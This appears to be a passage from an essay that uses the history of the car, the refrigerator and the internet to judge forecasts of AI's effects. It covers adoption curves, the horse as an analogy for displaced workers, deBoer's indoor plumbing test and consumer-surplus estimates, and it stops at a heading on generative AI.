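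Some farmers had already begun using the car to power other machines. In 1903 George Schmidt of Kansas told readers of a farm paper to block up the rear axle, run a belt around one wheel, and use the engine to drive a corn sheller, saw or pump. Others powered washing machines and cider presses this way, and one rancher used a Cadillac to shear sheep. In 1915 a Maine farmer was using his car for so many jobs that tax assessors couldn't decide whether it was a pleasure vehicle or farm machinery. The Model T became a favourite for such work.

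Most manufacturers had not planned for this and did not like it. When the farm paper asked seven of them about the practice in 1906, six firmly opposed it, mainly because it could damage the engine or gears. Henry Ford was friendlier to the idea. A 1903 photograph shows him sawing wood with one of his cars, and his company's magazines later printed stories about farmers who did the same. By the end of the First World War, at least 22 companies had sold kits for turning a car into a tractor, for $97.50 to $350. But in 1916, the year before it brought out its own truck and tractor, the Ford company threatened to drop dealers who converted its cars.

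It is unclear how many farmers used their cars as engines. In interviews with 23 New York farm families, seven recalled that they or their neighbours had used a car as a hay rake, pickup truck or power source, which suggests the practice was familiar but not universal. In *User-made Immobilities*, Kanger and Schot (2016) give users a broader role in building the American system of car travel, as citizens and advocates as well as customers. The car was therefore less single-purpose than the popular comparison implies, even though most people bought one for transport.

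### Effects that came after ownership

By 1930 Americans owned almost enough cars to seat the whole population at once. Critics had warned that rural families with cars would abandon the village store, the one-room school and the local church for larger ones further away, and between 1920 and 1940 many did.

Other parts of rural life changed much less. Kline and Pinch retell a 1919 account of an Ohio farm woman who left dinner in an insulated cooker, drove 41 miles to see her daughter in Cleveland, shopped there and drove home in time to serve a late supper. On ordinary days she used the car to sell butter and eggs. The car let her travel further and do more work, but she was still responsible for the housework. When people say life stayed recognisable, they mean this kind of continuity.

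The effects on cities took longer. *Putting the Car Before the Horse* (2024) places the peak of American car culture in the 1950s and 1960s, followed by dependence on the car. Congress approved funding for the interstate highways in 1956, and shopping centres with large car parks drew customers away from downtown. By the 1970 census, more Americans lived in suburbs than in central cities. Cheap mortgages and the postwar baby boom also helped the suburbs grow, but commuting from many of the new ones was impractical without a car. Boosters like Pope had predicted the number of cars, which is much easier than predicting where people would live once nearly everyone had one.

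The danger on the roads was obvious from the start. A New York farm woman complained in 1904 that a horse maddened by a car could kill the buggy's driver. Early laws dealt with that risk by making motorists slow down or stop for frightened horses. The eventual number of deaths was far greater than those early accidents suggested. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Transportation Indicators for Motor Vehicles and Airlines* (2003), 36,688 people died in 1955, or about six per 100 million vehicle miles. Deaths per mile fell by 22% between 1953 and 1959, but people drove 29% more, so the number of deaths hardly changed. Congress did not authorise federal safety standards for new cars until 1966, when Americans owned 78 million cars.

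Air pollution was harder to foresee. The early complaints that Kline and Pinch collected were mostly about speed, noise and frightened animals, and in cities cars could seem clean compared with horses, which left manure in the street. In the early 1950s the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit showed how sunlight turned exhaust and other fumes into smog in Los Angeles. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to sharply cut emissions from new cars. By then, Americans owned 89 million cars, and many people could not easily get to work without one.

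### The rise and fall of the horse

Mechanised transport at first increased the number of horses. Between 1850 and 1860, the American railway network grew from 8,589 to 30,599 miles, according to Kennedy's *Progress of Railroads in the United States for the Decade 1850-1860*. Over the same decade, the number of horses on farms rose from 4.3 million to 6.2 million, according to census figures in the US Department of Agriculture's *Horses, Mules, and Motor Vehicles* (1925). The population was growing and settlers were opening new farmland, so railways can't explain the whole increase.

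Railways replaced horses on long journeys but increased the demand for them on short ones. *Learning more from horse employment history*, an essay on LessWrong, gives an example from England. There were 29 daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830 and only one by 1833, after the railway opened. But passengers and goods still had to travel between the station and their final destination, and the number of horses working in transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

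Cars, trucks and tractors could eventually do almost all of a horse's work. The census counted 3.2 million horses living off American farms in 1910 and 1.7 million in 1920. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) cites an estimate of 380,000 for 1925, a fall of nearly 90% in fifteen years. The number of horses and mules on farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and took forty years to fall by a similar proportion. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) gives 19.1 million for 1930, 7.8 million for 1950 and under 3.4 million for 1958.

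Horses declined more slowly on farms because early tractors could plough but, unlike horses, couldn't cultivate a field with crops already growing in it. The first general-purpose tractor that could do so appeared in 1924. Around 1920, when cars were already common on farms, only 3.6% of farms had a tractor, according to Small Farmer's Journal's *Book Review Mule South to Tractor South*. The 1954 agricultural census counted about 4.69 million tractors and 4.1 million horses and mules, as Southeast AgNet (2026) reports.

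Counting the animals also makes the change look slower than it was. Farmers often kept horses they already owned long after they had cut back sharply on using them, much as mill owners kept their old shafts and belts. Olmstead and Rhode argue that the shift to tractors was much faster than historians had thought. Csorba found that about a third of farms still used horses or mules for some field work in 1956, but two thirds of those farms used them on fewer than ten days that year.

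### The horse as a warning about workers

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief warned that human labour would decline as horse labour had. *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (Brynjolfsson and McAfee, 2015) explains why the comparison worries people. The number of American horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, despite the telegraph and the railway. An observer in 1900 could have concluded that new machines always leave plenty of work for horses, but by 1960 the number had fallen by nearly 88%. People who expect AI to create enough new jobs because earlier machines did are relying on a similar record, which may not hold for a machine that can do nearly all the work a person can.

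A common reply is that workers who are worse than a machine at everything still have a comparative advantage, a task at which their disadvantage is smallest. *Learning more from horse employment history* uses made-up numbers to show why this might not have kept horses employed. Suppose a horse can plough one acre or haul 5 ton-miles in a day (one ton-mile is one ton moved one mile), while a tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse should plough, because each acre it finishes frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles. But if those 10 ton-miles earn less than it costs to keep the horse for a day, the farmer is better off without it. Workers could face the same problem if the market value of their labour fell below what they need to live on.

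The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, which made horses cheaper to keep but didn't stop their decline. In the discussion below the essay, its author concedes that other costs, such as shelter and the farmer's time, probably mattered more. This somewhat weakens the comparison with people, because AI might lower the price of a much wider range of necessities than the tractor did.

Another reply is that horses couldn't retrain, own property or vote. Horses did move from long coach routes to local deliveries, but they could do few kinds of work. People can do far more, and the tractor's effect on farm workers is evidence of this. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 the tractor had reduced the need for farm labour by the equivalent of 1.7 million workers, more than a quarter of the decline since 1910. Jobs in other industries drew many people off the land. But retraining only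 helps if there is other work that machines can't do more cheaply. Brynjolfsson and McAfee expected people to keep important physical and mental advantages over machines for at least another decade, a period that ended in 2025. They were more hopeful in the long run about jobs where customers want to deal with another person.

Unlike horses, people can own property and vote, which could protect them even if their labour lost most of its value. Alaska pays residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue ($1,884 each in 2014). Brynjolfsson and McAfee suggest that a similar scheme could share the income from robots, and they add that voters who got no such help could revolt. But the richest 1% held 48% of the world's wealth in 2014, so most people would depend on political decisions that they can't take for granted. Property and votes give people ways to avoid the horse's fate,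 but don't guarantee that they will keep their jobs.

The United States reached mass car ownership, defined here as one car for every five people, 44 years after Benz's patent and 22 years after the Model T. The interstate programme, the federal safety law and the Clean Air Act followed 26 to 40 years after that. This history supports a forecast that AI adoption will take decades and that its largest effects will come later still. It also supports the claim that society adjusts, but more than 250,000 people died on American roads between 1953 and 1959 alone, before Congress had authorised safety standards for cars.

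## The refrigerator

The refrigerator seems to fit the day-one argument nearly as well as the light bulb. People knew that milk sours in warm weather, and an electric refrigerator kept it cold from the day it was delivered. But many households already owned an icebox, a wooden cabinet cooled by a block of ice, so the new machine mostly did a familiar job better. Breweries had also used mechanical cooling for forty years before anyone could buy a refrigerator for the kitchen.

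### From the brewery to the kitchen

A household refrigerator lets a fluid evaporate in pipes inside the cabinet, which absorbs heat. It then compresses the vapour, which turns back into liquid outside the cabinet and releases the heat there. *The Advent of Mechanical Refrigeration Alters Daily Life and National Economies* traces the idea to early experimenters such as William Cullen, an eighteenth-century Scottish professor of medicine, who found that evaporation cools more strongly in a vacuum. Practical machines came much later. In the first half of the nineteenth century, people kept things cold with natural ice, which Norway shipped in large quantities to England and the rest of Europe.

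Brewers were the first businesses in the northern United States to use cooling machines extensively, according to History Magazine's *The Impact of Refrigeration*. S. Liebmann's Sons of Brooklyn installed one in 1870, and the machines let breweries make the same lager all year. Meatpackers followed from 1900, and by 1914 almost every American packing plant had an ammonia cooling system, according to Family Tree Magazine. These businesses had a lot of stock to lose and could employ people to look after a large machine, which probably explains why they bought cooling machines decades before households did.

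Gantz, in *G.E. Monitor Top Refrigerator*, dates the first household machine to 1911, when General Electric began selling a wooden model from France. By 1914 Alfred Mellowes had developed a self-contained refrigerator with the compressor at the bottom, which William Durant of General Motors later turned into the Frigidaire business. Kelvinator added automatic controls in 1918. Most home units still had only the cold box in the kitchen and needed other equipment in the basement. One 1922 model cost $714, one and a half times the price of a Model T. For a family that already had an icebox, the main benefit was no longer having to buy ice.

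General Electric's Monitor Top of 1927 was much easier to own. Its engineers sealed the compressor in a cylinder on top of the cabinet, which reminded people of the gun turret on the Civil War ship *Monitor*. The owner only had to clear a space and plug it in, according to *The General Electric Monitor Top Refrigerator*. It cost $525, gave off a lot of heat and contained poisonous chemicals, but it sold more than a million units, as Fryxell notes in *The History of the Refrigerator*.

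Even so, General Electric thought buyers needed instruction. It commissioned Alice Bradley, the principal of a cookery school, to write a book of menus and recipes for the new machine. Simanaitis (2015), in *Put It in the Monitor-Top*, quotes her comparing a new refrigerator to "having an Aladdin's lamp" without knowing how to rub it. *Cultures on Ice* (2023) describes the refrigerator in such books as "an elaborate dessert-making machine" with a few specialised uses, such as freezing chicken broth and clam juice for invalids. Bradley discussed food safety only briefly, under the question "Why a refrigerator?" She may have stressed frozen desserts because an icebox could already keep milk and butter cool. If so, the book is evidence that iceboxes had partly solved the problem of keeping food cold, and that General Electric had to give people another reason to spend $525.

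### Why it spread quickly

The share of American households with an electric refrigerator rose from 10% in 1930 to 56% in 1940, according to The Henry Ford museum's page *General Electric "Monitor-Top" Refrigerator, circa 1934*. A logistic curve through those two points has a growth rate of about 0.24 per year, which would take ownership from 10% to 90% in 18 years. Household electricity would have taken 29 years at its pace before the Depression. Two points can't show whether refrigerator ownership followed a logistic curve, and the Second World War probably disrupted its growth.

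Refrigerators needed electricity, which about 68% of homes already had in 1929 and roughly 80% had in 1940. Over those years, the share of wired homes with a refrigerator rose from about one in seven to seven in ten, while car registrations grew by less than 2% a year. Fryxell gives some of the credit to New Deal loans, which helped families pay for wiring. More manufacturers were also competing, with Norge entering the market in 1927 and Westinghouse in 1930. It is hard to say how much the loans or the competition mattered.

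The adoption lag depends heavily on the starting date. On the same curve, half of American households had a refrigerator by about 1939. That was 12 years after the Monitor Top, 28 years after the first household machine, and nearly 70 years after the Brooklyn brewery installed its cooling plant. Anyone using the refrigerator as a base rate for AI has to decide whether ChatGPT resembles the plug-in machine or the basement equipment that came before it.

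### Effects outside the kitchen

Refrigeration changed the food supply long before most families owned a refrigerator. From the 1890s, refrigerated rail cars carried Californian melons and lettuce to the East Coast in about a week, according to Food and City. Growers bred iceberg lettuce in this period because it withstood the cold better than other kinds. PBS's *The Conquest of Cold* argues that refrigeration did as much as the elevator to make large cities possible, because it let more people live far from the farms that fed them. Railways, telephones and factory jobs also helped cities grow, so refrigeration's share is uncertain.

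*The Triumph of the Egg* (Freidberg, 2015) draws on trade journals and newspapers to describe the disputed early years of cold storage, when many consumers distrusted refrigerated food. Buyers could not easily tell whether a cold egg was fresh or very old.

Cold storage could improve diets by moving perishable food from places and seasons where it was plentiful to those where it was scarce. In *Mechanical Refrigeration and the Integration of Perishable Commodity Markets*, Goodwin, Grennes and Craig study this as market integration, the degree to which prices in different places and seasons move together. Their 2004 article in Social Science History, *The Effect of Mechanical Refrigeration on Nutrition in the U.S.*, addresses the consequences for diets. The effect is hard to isolate because incomes, transport and public health were changing too. But any large nutritional gain from refrigeration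 before 1930 must have come mainly through warehouses, rail cars and shops, because nine in ten households still had no electric refrigerator. A base rate taken from household ownership would therefore date the effect on society several decades too late.

The most serious harm came from an attempt to make refrigerators safer. Early machines used toxic coolants, which could leak into the kitchen. Charles Kettering of General Motors asked the chemist Thomas Midgley to find something better, and Midgley came up with Freon, as Progress Is Fine recounts in *The Story of Frigidaire* (2014). Freon was neither poisonous nor flammable, but it and related chemicals drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight releases their chlorine. The chlorine destroys the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Chemists warned of this only in 1974, more than forty years after Midgley's discovery,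 and governments agreed in 1987 to limit the chemicals. Society did adjust, but for most of those forty years nobody knew about the harm.

### The indoor plumbing test

Few people would give up their refrigerator, and one way to judge how much an invention matters is by how hard it would be to live without. In *The Indoor Plumbing Test*, deBoer applies this test to AI. He proposes spending a month without AI and then a month without indoor plumbing, and seeing which is worse. The economist Robert Gordon posed a similar choice in 2012, between indoor plumbing and everything invented since 2002.

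In *No, I Mean It*, deBoer sets rules for anyone willing to try living without plumbing. They can't use a toilet or tap anywhere, including at a gym or a McDonald's. They can't eat in restaurants, and their water must come from a well, a natural source or bottles of spring water. He expects them to miss plumbing far more than they would miss chatbots, partly because living without it carries a risk of cholera and typhoid. He argues that people who would choose plumbing over chatbots can't coherently claim that language models matter more than fire or electricity.

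deBoer also asks what AI lets people do that they could not do before. The version of his essay in The Free Press uses the aeroplane as a model: before it people couldn't fly, and afterwards they could. His answer for AI, in 2025, was very little. He thought ChatGPT handled information no better than an educated adult and that image generators made nothing a person couldn't make. That was a judgement about the systems of the time, and it needs revisiting whenever they improve.

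The older inventions do much worse on this second question than deBoer allows. People had light before the bulb, cold food before the refrigerator, and water before plumbing, though someone had to carry it from the well. These inventions mostly made an existing good cheaper, cleaner, safer and less work. deBoer complains that AI "just offloads work", but that also describes a water pipe. He counts the replacement of oil lamps by electric bulbs as socially important, though it would barely register by the aeroplane standard. His better argument is about the size of the improvement. Plumbing and refrigeration prevented a great many illnesses, and he is right to ask what AI has done on that scale.

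One of deBoer's readers had lived without either plumbing or modern information technology. The reader grew up in rural China with a hand pump, a brick privy that the family took turns shovelling out, and almost no books beyond those that happened to be nearby. Life without plumbing would be unpleasant, the reader wrote, but "I'd still recognizably be me", whereas growing up without the information age would have produced a different mind. This is a single recollection, and it concerns information technology in general more than chatbots, but it shows that the answer isn't as obvious as deBoer thinks, even to someone who knows what a month without plumbing involves.

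### Putting a price on going without

Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) turned the same question into an experiment in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*. They asked American Facebook users whether they would leave the site for a month in return for a payment. Each person saw one offer between $1 and $1,000. The researchers picked one respondent in every 200 and carried out that person's choice, paying only after checking that the person had stayed off Facebook. An untruthful answer could therefore leave someone with a worse deal. The median user wanted about $48 in 2016 and $38 in 2017, though the samples were too small to establish that the value had fallen.

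In a separate exercise without real payments, respondents repeatedly chose the best and worst options from lists of things they might lose for a year. Having no toilets at home ranked worst, below even earning $20,000 less. Losing the whole internet ranked as less bad than earning $5,000 less. This is good support for deBoer's view of plumbing, at least as a ranking.

The dollar amounts are much less reliable. Losing all search engines ranked between pay cuts of $500 and $1,000 in that exercise. But when the researchers asked a different sample how much money they would accept to go without search engines for a year, the median answer was $17,530, more than 17 times the top of that range. Brynjolfsson and colleagues explain that the ranking exercise comes closer to measuring what people would pay for a service, which is usually less than they would demand for giving it up. The two methods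 still put goods in a similar order.

The first widely reported estimate of generative AI's consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it, appeared in 2025. In a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated the surplus for American users in 2024 at $97 billion, compared with revenue of about $7 billion. Slides by Collis show that they multiplied 82.3 million users by $98 a month over twelve months.

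Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, describe the method in detail. They asked users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for one of seven sums between $1 and $500. This time the question was hypothetical and nobody received a payment for going without. The researchers then fitted a curve to the answers, which can be written as

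share who refuse an offer of p dollars = 1 / (1 + (p/m)^b)

Here m is the median value, the offer that half the users would refuse, and b controls how quickly refusals fall as the offer rises. The area under this curve from $0 to $500 gives the average value per user. In March 2026 the average was $124.50 a month, but the median was about $11. Most of the total comes from a minority of users who would be very reluctant to lose AI. About 12% refused even $500, and the calculation leaves out any value above that. If they all valued a month of AI at $1,000, the average would rise by about $60, or nearly half.

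Multiplying the averages by the number of users gives $116 billion a year for July 2025 and $172 billion for March 2026. In *What is generative AI worth?*, Nguyen estimates $183 billion for July 2026. The increase since March came from new users, while the value per user fell slightly.

The medians are a useful check on these large totals. The typical AI user in March 2026 wanted about a quarter of what the typical Facebook user had wanted ten years earlier. The comparison is rough because the Facebook offers involved real money and the AI offers didn't. Still, hardly anyone thinks Facebook mattered more than electricity, and a measure that puts Facebook well ahead of AI for the typical user probably captures something narrower than importance to society.

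### What both measures miss

Both deBoer's test and the experiments measure what a technology is worth to people when they are asked. For AI that value has risen quickly. A small survey in December 2024 found a median of 52 cents a month, and the figure fifteen months later was about twenty times as high. The refrigerator's value must have changed too, for reasons that had little to do with the machine itself. A family that gave one up in 1930 could go back to the icebox and the corner grocery. Over the following decades refrigerators replaced frequent shopping trips and made frozen food popular, so a family that gave one up later had much less to fall back on.

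deBoer's test therefore favours old technologies. It compares plumbing, after people have built houses and cities around it, with a product that had been on the market for about two and a half years when he wrote. A fairer test would compare the two at the same age, but nobody can run it. His result is good evidence against the claim that AI already matters more than plumbing, and weak evidence about how much it will matter in 2050.

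Neither measure captures what a technology does to people who don't use it. Someone who unplugs the refrigerator for a month can still buy meat and lettuce that stayed cold all the way to the shop. deBoer's rules make a similar exception, since participants may eat food that farmers grew with modern irrigation. The test therefore measures the loss of the household appliance but not the loss of a refrigerated food supply, where refrigeration had much of its effect. The measures can also overstate a loss, because a person who leaves a messaging service alone loses touch with friends who stay on it. Students in a European laboratory wanted a median of €536 to give up WhatsApp for a month, and told the researchers that they relied on it to coordinate with family and friends. The amount would probably be lower if everyone left together.

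The price an owner puts on a refrigerator also leaves out harms to other people. Econlife points out that refrigerators reduce foodborne disease but also lead people to buy and waste more food, and that they increase energy use and greenhouse gas emissions. An owner in 1950 who named a price for giving up the refrigerator would not have counted the damage to the ozone layer, because nobody knew about it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their figures for AI leave out possible addiction, the loss or gain of expertise, and any change in the pace of scientific discovery. The figures also can't measure AI's effect on jobs. A translator who gives up chatbots for a month still has to compete with translators who use them, and some clients still won't hire a translator at all. She might demand a high price for giving up chatbots even if AI had made translators as a group worse off.

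## The internet

The internet fits the day-one argument worst of the four inventions. Its builders had a specific problem in mind, but solving it isn't what made the internet popular. ARPANET, the American military research network that grew into the internet, started in 1969, when computers were so expensive that researchers had to share them. According to BBVA OpenMind, scientists and their government sponsors wanted such networks to give more people access to scarce machines, let distant colleagues work together, and advance computer science.

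Within a few years, the researchers were mostly using the network to write to each other. In March 1972 Ray Tomlinson, of the engineering firm BBN, wrote software for sending and reading messages, because ARPANET's developers needed an easy way to coordinate their work. In July Larry Roberts added a program that could list, file, forward and answer messages. Email was the network's largest application for more than a decade afterward, according to *History of the Internet*. Elon University estimates that email made up three quarters of all traffic by 1973.

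The public took much longer to see the internet as useful. In a 1983 poll described by Pew Research Center, only 1.4% of American adults used a home computer to exchange information over the telephone. Among owners of home computers, 45% said that sending and receiving messages on them would be "not very" useful. Many people now use "the internet" to mean the web, which Tim Berners-Lee proposed in 1989 at CERN, the European physics laboratory, twenty years after ARPANET began.

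Even in 1995, most people who went online did little there. Pew Research Center's *Americans Going Online…Explosive Growth, Uncertain Destinations* reports that 53% of online users used email at least once a week, but only 30% read news online that often, and 8% had bought anything online in the past month. Only 3% of Americans had ever visited the web. Among online users, 32% said they would miss going online "a lot", while 63% of computer users said the same of their computers and 58% of newspaper readers said it of their papers.

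Email supports the day-one argument, because it did a specific, useful job and anyone who went online could use it from the first evening. Of those who used it for personal reasons, 59% said they were in touch with family and friends more often. But online shopping, video, maps and banking had barely begun, and these uses account for much of what people now mean when they say that the internet changed society.

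### Equipment people already owned

Going online in 1995 required little new infrastructure. About 36% of American households had a computer. In 18 million homes the computer came with a modem, which sends data over an ordinary telephone line, and more than 8 million of those homes did not use it. These households could get online by plugging the modem into the telephone socket and paying for a subscription. According to the Stanford Institute for the Quantitative Study of Society, 65% of households had a computer by about 2000 and 43% had an internet connection. Roughly two thirds of the homes that could easily connect had therefore done so.

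The table gives the share of people online. The American figures come from Pew Research Center surveys, including *Americans' Use of Internet, Broadband in 2026* (2026). The world figures for 2000 and 2010 come from Our World in Data's *The Internet's history has just begun* and Our World in Data (2024). The other world figures are estimates by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, taken from ITU (2026) and ABC Color's *La tasa de personas conectadas a internet en el mundo supera por primera vez el 75 %* (2026).

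| Year | US adults online | World population online |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 14% | – |
| 2000 | 52% | under 7% |
| 2005 | 68% | 15% |
| 2010 | 76% | 30% |
| 2019 | 90% | 50% |
| 2026 | 97% | 76% |

A forecaster who fitted a logistic curve to the American figures for 1995 and 2000 would have found a growth rate, r, of about 0.38 and expected 90% of adults to be online by 2006. The actual share in 2006 was 71%, and it didn't reach 90% until 2019. The early figures therefore made the internet's spread look about twice as fast as it was. Pew changed its questions and methods over the years, but that can hardly explain an error of 13 years.

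People who were still offline in 2000 tended to be older and poorer than those already online. That year, 70% of adults under 30 used the internet, compared with 14% of those over 65 and 34% of those in households earning less than $30,000. Many of the people offline had no computer, so they could not cheaply add the internet to something they already owned. Home broadband also took time to spread, rising from 1% of adults in early 2000 to 51% in September 2007. It has stayed between 77% and 80% since 2021.

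The internet has spread more slowly worldwide. A logistic curve through the ITU's figures for 2005 and 2026 implies that the share of people online will take about 32 years to rise from 10% to 90%, close to the 29 years implied by the early spread of electricity in American homes. About 2 billion people were still offline in 2026, but 97% of the world's population lived within reach of at least a 3G mobile signal, so a lack of coverage doesn't explain why most of them were offline. Price may be one reason, since a basic mobile data plan costs 6.1% of average income in the least developed countries, against 1.2% in the typical country.

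As with the refrigerator, the internet's adoption lag depends on the starting date. Half of American adults were online by 2000, which was 31 years after ARPANET, 11 years after Berners-Lee's proposal, and about six years after web browsers became available. Gordon (2000) points out the same problem with television in *Does the 'New Economy' Measure up to the Great Inventions of the Past?* Some published data suggested that television took more than 25 years to reach half of American households, but it took seven years counting from the first commercial station in 1947.

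### Computers and the productivity statistics

Businesses used computers long before the web, and economists expected to see the benefits in the productivity figures. The economist Robert Solow wrote in *We'd Better Watch Out*, a 1987 book review in The New York Times, that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." This puzzle became known as the Solow paradox. American output per hour grew by 3.4% a year from 1948 to 1973 but by only 1.2% a year from 1979 to 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology.

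One explanation, reviewed in *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett 1999), was that computers weren't really everywhere, since they made up only a small part of the economy's stock of equipment and buildings. Another, which Paul David suggested in 1990, was that computers would raise productivity only after a delay, as factory motors had.

Soon afterwards, growth in output per hour rose to about 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004, more than twice the earlier rate. It then fell to about 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2016, even though far more people were online and most Americans got smartphones. The surge in factory productivity after electrification also lasted about ten years but was much larger.

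Gordon was sceptical even during the boom. He separated the long-run productivity trend from the temporary lift that comes when the economy is growing quickly, and traced the acceleration to two sources. Manufacturers of computers and other durable goods had become much more efficient, and the rest of the economy had bought a great many computers. In the 88% of the economy outside durable manufacturing, trend growth in total factor productivity had slowed. Productivity gains in the computer industry therefore don't show that its customers became more productive.

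He gave several reasons why the internet might do less for its users than electricity had. People have a fixed number of hours, so time online mostly replaced television, reading or other games. Much of the information was already available in airline timetables and printed encyclopedias. Companies often built websites to protect their share of the market, as Barnes & Noble did when Amazon began selling books, and that spending shifted customers between sellers without producing more books. Mail-order firms paid for a website on top of their catalogue. People also shopped and traded shares online during working hours.

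Gordon cites a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt in which firms earned a gross return of more than 50% a year on computers, compared with 15 to 20% on other investments. If part of that return came from taking business from rivals, each firm could profit while the economy as a whole gained much less.

Gordon also rejected David's comparison of computers with electric motors in factories. He argued that electric motors were expensive and unreliable at first, whereas computers had worked well from the start, and airlines, banks and insurers had used them since the 1960s and 1970s. He gave his own word processor as an example of the falling value of extra computing power. The big improvement was no longer having to retype a whole page to correct it, and each later version added less. He therefore expected computers to bring smaller benefits in the future than they already had.

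This argument's weak point is that it mostly considers uses that already existed. A faster computer does little for someone typing a letter, but it makes video calls possible. Gordon checked for new uses by reasoning that, if the internet had created important ones, people should have started buying more computing power for each fall in its price. Instead, a 1% fall in price went with a rise of about 2% in quantity between 1972 and 1987, but only about 1.1% between 1995 and 1999. That was reasonable evidence at the time, though it covered only the web's first few years. Gordon was right that the surge in productivity growth would fade, but it lasted about four years after he wrote, so he was too early in treating the best gains as over.

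Others think the statistics understate the internet's effect, because they record little or nothing for a free search or a free encyclopedia. Gordon replied that the statistics had probably missed even more of the benefit from the great inventions, as the price of light suggests. He also argued that the heaviest users of computers, such as wholesalers and law firms, mainly sell to other businesses, so any hidden improvement should show up in their customers' output. This second argument holds for business software but not for free services, which go straight to consumers.

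By a rough calculation, free services probably can't account for the whole slowdown. If output per hour had kept growing at 2.8% a year after 2004, it would have been about 19% higher in 2016 than it was. In the ranking exercise by Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers, respondents valued the whole internet at less than $5,000 a year, or about 9% of American output per person in 2016. Part of that value existed before 2005, so it can't explain the later slowdown. But the much larger sums people demanded to give up search engines would fill the gap, so the conclusion depends on which method is more trustworthy.

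Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson are more optimistic about such episodes. They argue that impressive technology and disappointing statistics naturally occur together while an economy restructures, so the statistics aren't evidence against the technology. Their argument fits the years before 1995 well. It is harder to apply to the slowdown after 2004, when many businesses had already reorganised around computers, unless a second, larger gain was still to come.

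### Plumbing or the internet

Gordon proposed asking people in Minneapolis to choose between indoor plumbing and the internet, and people in Houston to choose between air conditioning and the internet, to show how much more the older inventions mattered. The essayist Gwern, in *Plumbing vs Internet, Revisited*, recalls agreeing with him in 2000. Gwern had gone without plumbing for months in all, on camping trips and during power cuts, and thought that was worse than losing a dial-up connection, some chat and a few websites. At the time, shipping cost too much to make online shopping worthwhile, and the English Wikipedia did not exist.

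By 2005 Gwern had broadband, bought things from Amazon because shipping was free, and edited Wikipedia. Teachers had begun to assume that students could get online when setting work. Gwern was no longer sure of the answer, but would probably have chosen the internet. By 2010 Gwern had no doubt, because too many jobs and everyday tasks depended on it. Even programmers writing free software struggled to work offline, since their tools might need to download other programs at any moment. By 2015 Gwern's relatives who avoided the internet were relying on other people to use it for them, and the 2020 pandemic showed how much of life had moved online. Gwern writes that by 2025 nobody remembered Gordon's question, although deBoer was asking nearly the same one about AI that year.

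Gwern also quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who stayed with farmers in Yunnan, one of the poorer parts of China. Their homes had no running water, toilets or mains electricity, but the farmers had social media accounts and mobile phones, which they charged from solar panels. Kelly thought they could have afforded to build an outhouse and had chosen connection instead.

Many readers disagreed with *Plumbing vs. Internet, Revisited* when Ariarule posted it on the forum Hacker News in November 2025. One objected that Kelly's farmers reveal little about preferences, because a phone costs far less than pipes, drains and an extra room. Others said that Gwern had answered the wrong question, since one person who gives up plumbing can dig a latrine but a whole city that did so would get cholera. One reader wrote that losing the internet everywhere would return the world to the 1980s, while losing plumbing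 would return it to the 1780s. Another thought that this exaggerated the problem, since people lived in multi-storey buildings for centuries by carrying water up and chamber pots down.

The objection about cities is convincing, so I still judge plumbing more important to society than the internet. Judging by the ranking exercise, most Americans would probably choose plumbing for themselves too. But the objection doesn't affect the most useful part of Gwern's essay, which is that the same person gave different answers as the internet got older. Gwern was reconstructing those earlier opinions from memory, and one enthusiastic user is a small sample, but surveys moved in the same direction. In 2014, 46% of American adults said the internet would be very hard or impossible to give up, compared with 35% for television (Wladawsky-Berger, 2014).

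Gordon's judgement was sensible for the internet of 2000. Later changes were mostly in the products and services around it. When he wrote, 1% of adults had broadband at home, Wikipedia had not started, and the iPhone was seven years away. Anyone who judges a technology a few years after its launch is partly guessing about complements that nobody has built yet, and Gordon could not include these in his comparison.

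That lesson doesn't justify optimism about every new technology, because the complements may never arrive. In the 1995 survey, 40% of people with a CD-ROM drive said they would miss it a lot, a larger share than said the same about going online. A forecaster who ranked the two technologies by users' attachment would have favored the CD-ROM.

### Forecasts from the 1990s

Some enthusiasts were right about the timing. In October 1995 Business Week ran the cover line "Productivity to the Rescue", just before productivity growth picked up, and even Gordon called this prescient. In 2000 an analyst at Forrester Research expected half of American households to be online by the end of the year, which was nearly right. In May 1999 Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, suggested that faster productivity growth reflected, at least in part, a deep and continuing change in the economy.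 The faster growth lasted for the next five years but not through the ten after that.

Longer-range forecasts were less accurate. In a 1996 book quoted in The New York Review of Books, the consultant Michael Moynihan predicted that the "information superhighway" would be the greatest single source of growth and wealth for two decades. He was much closer to right about wealth than about growth, because internet companies created enormous fortunes over that period but productivity growth was weak for more than half of it.

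Sceptics underestimated the internet. In Newsweek in February 1995, the astronomer Clifford Stoll mocked the idea that people would soon buy books and newspapers over the internet. That December Robert Metcalfe, who helped invent the Ethernet standard for connecting computers, predicted in InfoWorld that the internet would collapse during 1996. It did not, and over the year to October 1996 the share of online Americans who had used the web rose from about a fifth to nearly three quarters, according to Pew Research Center. Both predictions are famous because they were so wrong, so they can't show how often either side was correct.

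Gordon's forecasts are more informative because he gave his reasons. He thought computers could replace people only to a limited extent, and wrote that trucks would always need at least one driver. That held for about 25 years, until companies began testing freight deliveries without a driver. He also doubted that online shops could keep selling at a loss. In 1999 Amazon lost 44 cents for every dollar of sales, eToys lost $1.10 and drugstore.com lost $3.32. Investors stopped paying for such losses, and eToys went bankrupt in 2001. Amazon survived and became one of the world's largest retailers, so a forecast that was right about most of these companies would have missed the one that most changed how people shop.

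## Generative AI since 2022

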